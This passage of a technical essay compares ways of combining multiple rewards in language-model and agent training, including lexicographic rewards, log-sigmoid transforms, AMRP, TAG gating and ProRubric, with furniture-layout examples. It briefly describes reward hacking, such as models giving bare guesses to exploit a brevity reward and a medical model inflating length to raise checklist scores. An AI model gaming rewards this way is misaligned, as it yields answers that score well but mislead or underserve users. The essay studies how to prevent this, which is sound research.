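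Turning a priority order into a single reward is also easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores each idea on five primary and four secondary yes-or-no items. Its "lexicographic" reward counts only the primary items if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise. Under the printed formula, an idea that meets every item earns 5, while an idea that meets three primary items and all the secondary ones earns 7. Meeting a fourth primary item would lower the second idea's reward from 7 to 4. Awarding five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item would fix this, because the four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

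### Making a sum mean "all must hold"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but change each reward before adding it. They work with reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

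For each property, they choose a reference answer that is just good enough. For harmlessness, this can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The transformed reward is the logarithm of the chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference, and the composite is

log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + … + log σ(rₖ − referenceₖ)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given answer, the composite is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good enough on every property. In the paper's example, two answers have the same total before the transformation:

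| Answer | Chance of being good enough on A | Chance of being good enough on B | Sum of raw rewards, relative to the references | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The transformation also reduces the incentive to perfect something that is already good. Raising the chance of success on one property from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the raw reward but only about 0.01 to the transformed one.

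Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success when a separate reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both when they trained the model and when they picked the best of up to 191 answers. Picking among existing answers involves little reward hacking, so most of the gain probably came from the new way of combining the rewards.

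The reference values, instead of weights, determine how much each property counts. If a property's reference is low, the property soon counts as good enough and the optimiser mainly improves the others. If the reference is too high, the curve is almost straight over the answers the model can produce, and the composite behaves like an ordinary sum again. Wang and colleagues had to choose these values by judgement, for instance the median or 75th percentile of the original model's scores.

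Guideline formulas such as OID-PPO's don't produce probabilities, so a developer would first have to ask designers whether various rooms are acceptable on each guideline and fit a curve to their answers. The result would still be a sum of separate curves and would have the same problem with the blocked wardrobe as the geometric mean.

### Shifting weight during training

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), the method of Yuan and colleagues, addresses premise 4, that every term still gives a signal where the optimiser is working. It keeps the weighted sum but moves weight towards terms that are lagging, unstable or stalled. In the standard version, every weight starts at 1, and after each training step the software does the following:

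1. It updates a running average μ of each reward, its standard deviation s, and Δ, the latest change in that average.
2. It calculates three factors for each reward, where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is always positive and grows with x:
   - shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all the averages − μ))
   - volatility = 1 + s/μ
   - stagnation = softplus(−5Δ)
3. It multiplies the three factors together and rescales the results so that the weights average 1.

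Suppose 10% of answers to mathematics problems are correct, while 95% have the right format and 95% an acceptable length. If each reward is 0 or 1 and none has changed recently, the stagnation factors are equal and cancel out:

| Reward | Average | Shortfall factor | Volatility factor | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 2.89 | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Format | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
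| Length | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 0.07 |

A correct answer that fails on format and length now earns 2.87, and a wrong answer that passes on both earns 0.13. Under equal weights, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer would earn 2.

In the mathematics experiment described earlier, AMRP reached an accuracy of 60.7, compared with 37.5 for equal weights. Of two earlier adaptive methods, the one that gives more weight to low-scoring rewards reached 43.5, and the one that gives more weight to fast-improving rewards reached 51.2. Removing any one of AMRP's three factors lowered accuracy to about 56 or 57. AMRP also raised accuracy with other algorithms, by 4.7 points with GDPO and about 3.5 points with PPO.

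The method is somewhat sensitive to its settings. Accuracy ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 across the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, and the worst setting did slightly worse than the untrained model. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to evaluate answers, also adapts the weights on its rewards, so that weight can shift from saturated rewards to harder ones that still give a signal.

AMRP has no information about which reward matters most. It gave accuracy more weight because accuracy was low, and in these experiments the hardest reward happened to be the important one. In OID-PPO it would probably give more weight to the pathway term because of its low ceiling, which would strengthen the agent's incentive to move furniture away from the door. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP "does not validate the rewards themselves". A developer can multiply the weights by fixed priorities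 to build in a preference, but this made little difference in the mathematics task, where accuracy was 60.2.

At any moment, AMRP is still a weighted sum, so it can't make the halfway desk the best. With the desk at the window, nearness to the shelves would lag and gain weight. Once the desk moved to the shelves, daylight would lag, and the agent might keep moving the desk back and forth.

### Rewarding the extras only when the main goal is met

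Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), from Li and colleagues, drops the symmetry between guidelines. One reward is the anchor, and the others count only to the extent that a design meets it:

R = anchor × (1 + λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The λs set how much the secondary rewards r₁, r₂ and so on are worth. With a single secondary reward and λ = 1, TAG differs from the plain average in only one case:

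| Anchor | Secondary reward | Plain average | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

That one change reverses the result in Li and colleagues' two-strategy model. In the earlier example, the auxiliary strategy's expected reward falls from 0.550 to 0.100, while the primary strategy's stays at 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that in this model, with correctness as the anchor, GRPO converges to the primary strategy from any starting point, as long as that strategy sometimes succeeds and the two goals aren't perfectly compatible.

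The experiments agree with the theory. These are the results for the larger Qwen model with correctness and brevity as the two rewards:

| Training reward | At least one of four answers correct | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

TAG is slightly less accurate than training on correctness alone but produces almost three times as many answers that are both correct and short. In programming, where the second reward was for speed, TAG kept the larger model's success rate at 0.595, compared with 0.350 for the plain average.

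A developer can choose the anchor by hand, but Li and colleagues also propose an automatic test. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far it drifts from the original. The measure is the average, per token of the new model's text, of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the original)

The reward that causes the least drift becomes the anchor. The reasoning is that an exploitable reward pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering every problem with a bare guess. Correctness became the anchor every time the test was run. In mathematics, the other rewards caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness did.

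However, low drift doesn't show that a reward is important. If every output already satisfies a reward, GRPO has nothing to learn from it, so the model would hardly drift and the test would choose that reward as the anchor. The anchor would then always equal 1, and TAG would become an ordinary weighted sum of the remaining rewards. The test also makes little sense for an agent such as OID-PPO, which starts from random placements, because any useful guideline would have to move it far from them.

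In design, the choice of anchor can change which room scores higher. With every λ equal to 1, the even room scores 0.67 whichever guideline is the anchor. The uneven room scores 0.05 if its weak guideline is the anchor, but 0.77 if any other one is. TAG therefore protects only the guideline the developer chooses as the anchor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TAG assumes a single primary objective, but a room needs clear paths, usable furniture and enough light.

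### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a rule for longer lists. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, using checklists of criteria as the reward. A language model then judged the answers on coverage (how many checklist-style criteria an answer meets) and appropriateness (how well it meets separate criteria written by physicians). With the standard weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

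The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

R = Σ (weight of the group × 1 if all its criteria hold, otherwise 0) / total weight

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Under this formula, an answer that is likely to fail one criterion in a group gains little by meeting easier ones in the same group.

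| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered almost a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way the scores were combined was part of the problem. The all-or-nothing rule may not be essential, since partial credit did about as well. With a single group, all the samples had the same reward in about two thirds of the batches that GRPO compared, which weakened the training signal.

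The model trained with ProRubric still scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric adds up the groups' scores, so the model can still earn a higher reward by writing more, and its answers remained over three times as long as the untrained model's. On science questions, grouping the guidelines in their original wording helped much less than rewriting each group as a single description.

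For furniture, grouping has an advantage that the geometric mean and TAG lack. Suppose a developer counts the clear space in front of the wardrobe only if people can reach the wardrobe, and then adds the score for balance. Layout C then scores 1.4 to layout D's 1.0 when the wardrobe is reachable, and layout D scores 0.7 to layout C's 0.5 when it isn't, as the designer wanted. However, the developer has to know which guidelines depend on each other, and a long list can contain many such pairs.

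### Giving the trade-off back to people

All of these rules need someone to choose thresholds, priorities, reference values or groups. A developer can instead learn the trade-off from people's choices. Usually, the developer shows a person two designs at a time and looks for weights that give the preferred design a higher score.

A single comparison can be informative. Layout A from the first section scores 0.9 for clear paths and 0.3 for balance, while layout B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the designer prefers A, the weight w on clear paths must satisfy

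0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w)

which means that w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. One answer has ruled out equal weights. Comparisons can also reveal that no weights will do, as when a designer prefers the halfway desk to both extremes. Real answers are noisy, so a developer would look for a pattern of such contradictions before giving up on the weighted sum.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interactive Reward Tuning* that comparing designs in pairs is slow because people see only two at a time and can't direct the search. Their system trains one agent that can follow many sets of weights, then shows the resulting behaviours as points on a map, with similar ones close together. The user selects a cluster, sees its weights and sample videos, and narrows the search. Once the user settles on a set of weights, the system trains the agent further on them.

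In one example, the user wants a simulated walker to do the splits, and the reward has four terms, including straight legs and a straight torso. The largest cluster puts most of the weight on straightness, and its walkers keep their bodies straight and fall over. The user can dismiss the whole cluster after watching a few videos and move on to one that rewards the angle between the thighs.

The system needed 15 queries to reach average utilities of 0.95 and 0.97 under two models of how users choose, which was 2.6% and 7.5% better than pairwise comparison. The users were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether people find the map easier to use. In Muslimani and colleagues' later experiment, people tuned weights, but with a different kind of help. Shi and colleagues' method also keeps the weighted sum, so it can only find compromises that some set of weights selects.

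Showing the designer a set of Pareto-optimal designs avoids choosing weights. The software keeps the reward profiles separate, removes every design that another one dominates, and lets the designer pick from the rest. This method doesn't need premise 3 and needs very little of premise 2, because checking for dominance requires only the order of the scores on each guideline.

When the list of guidelines is long, few designs dominate each other, which leaves the designer many to choose from. If 100 designs have independent random scores on two guidelines, about 5 of them are undominated on average. With six guidelines, about 59 are. A map like Shi and colleagues' could make such a large set easier to explore. The designer also has to be available for each room, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

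### What no combination rule can repair

Any rule that uses only the guideline scores rates two designs equally if their scores are identical. Suppose two living rooms have the same scores on all six of OID-PPO's guidelines, but in one of them the armchairs are too far apart for conversation. The average, the minimum, the geometric mean and any set of adaptive weights will rate the rooms equally, because none of the six scores reflects the difference. To distinguish the rooms, the developer has to add a term for the spacing of the armchairs. Part of ProRubric's gain came from a similar addition. Its failure clauses cover faults that the original criteria didn't mention, and appropriateness was 2.3 points lower without them.

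Changing how the scores are combined doesn't correct a term that mismeasures its guideline. OID-PPO's pathway score can rise when one chair moves further from the door and blocks the way to another chair. If the other five scores stay the same, any rule that rewards a higher pathway score will prefer the blocked room. Some of the alternatives also give a faulty term more influence than the average does. The minimum and AMRP both concentrate on a term that scores too low, a gate can reject a good room because its threshold is badly chosen, and a priority order lets the first term decide almost every comparison.

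People can sometimes catch these faults if they see the designs as well as the scores. A designer looking at the two living rooms would notice the armchairs at once. But if the software shows only undominated designs, a room with well-placed armchairs may never appear, because another room scores slightly higher on each of the six guidelines the software does measure.
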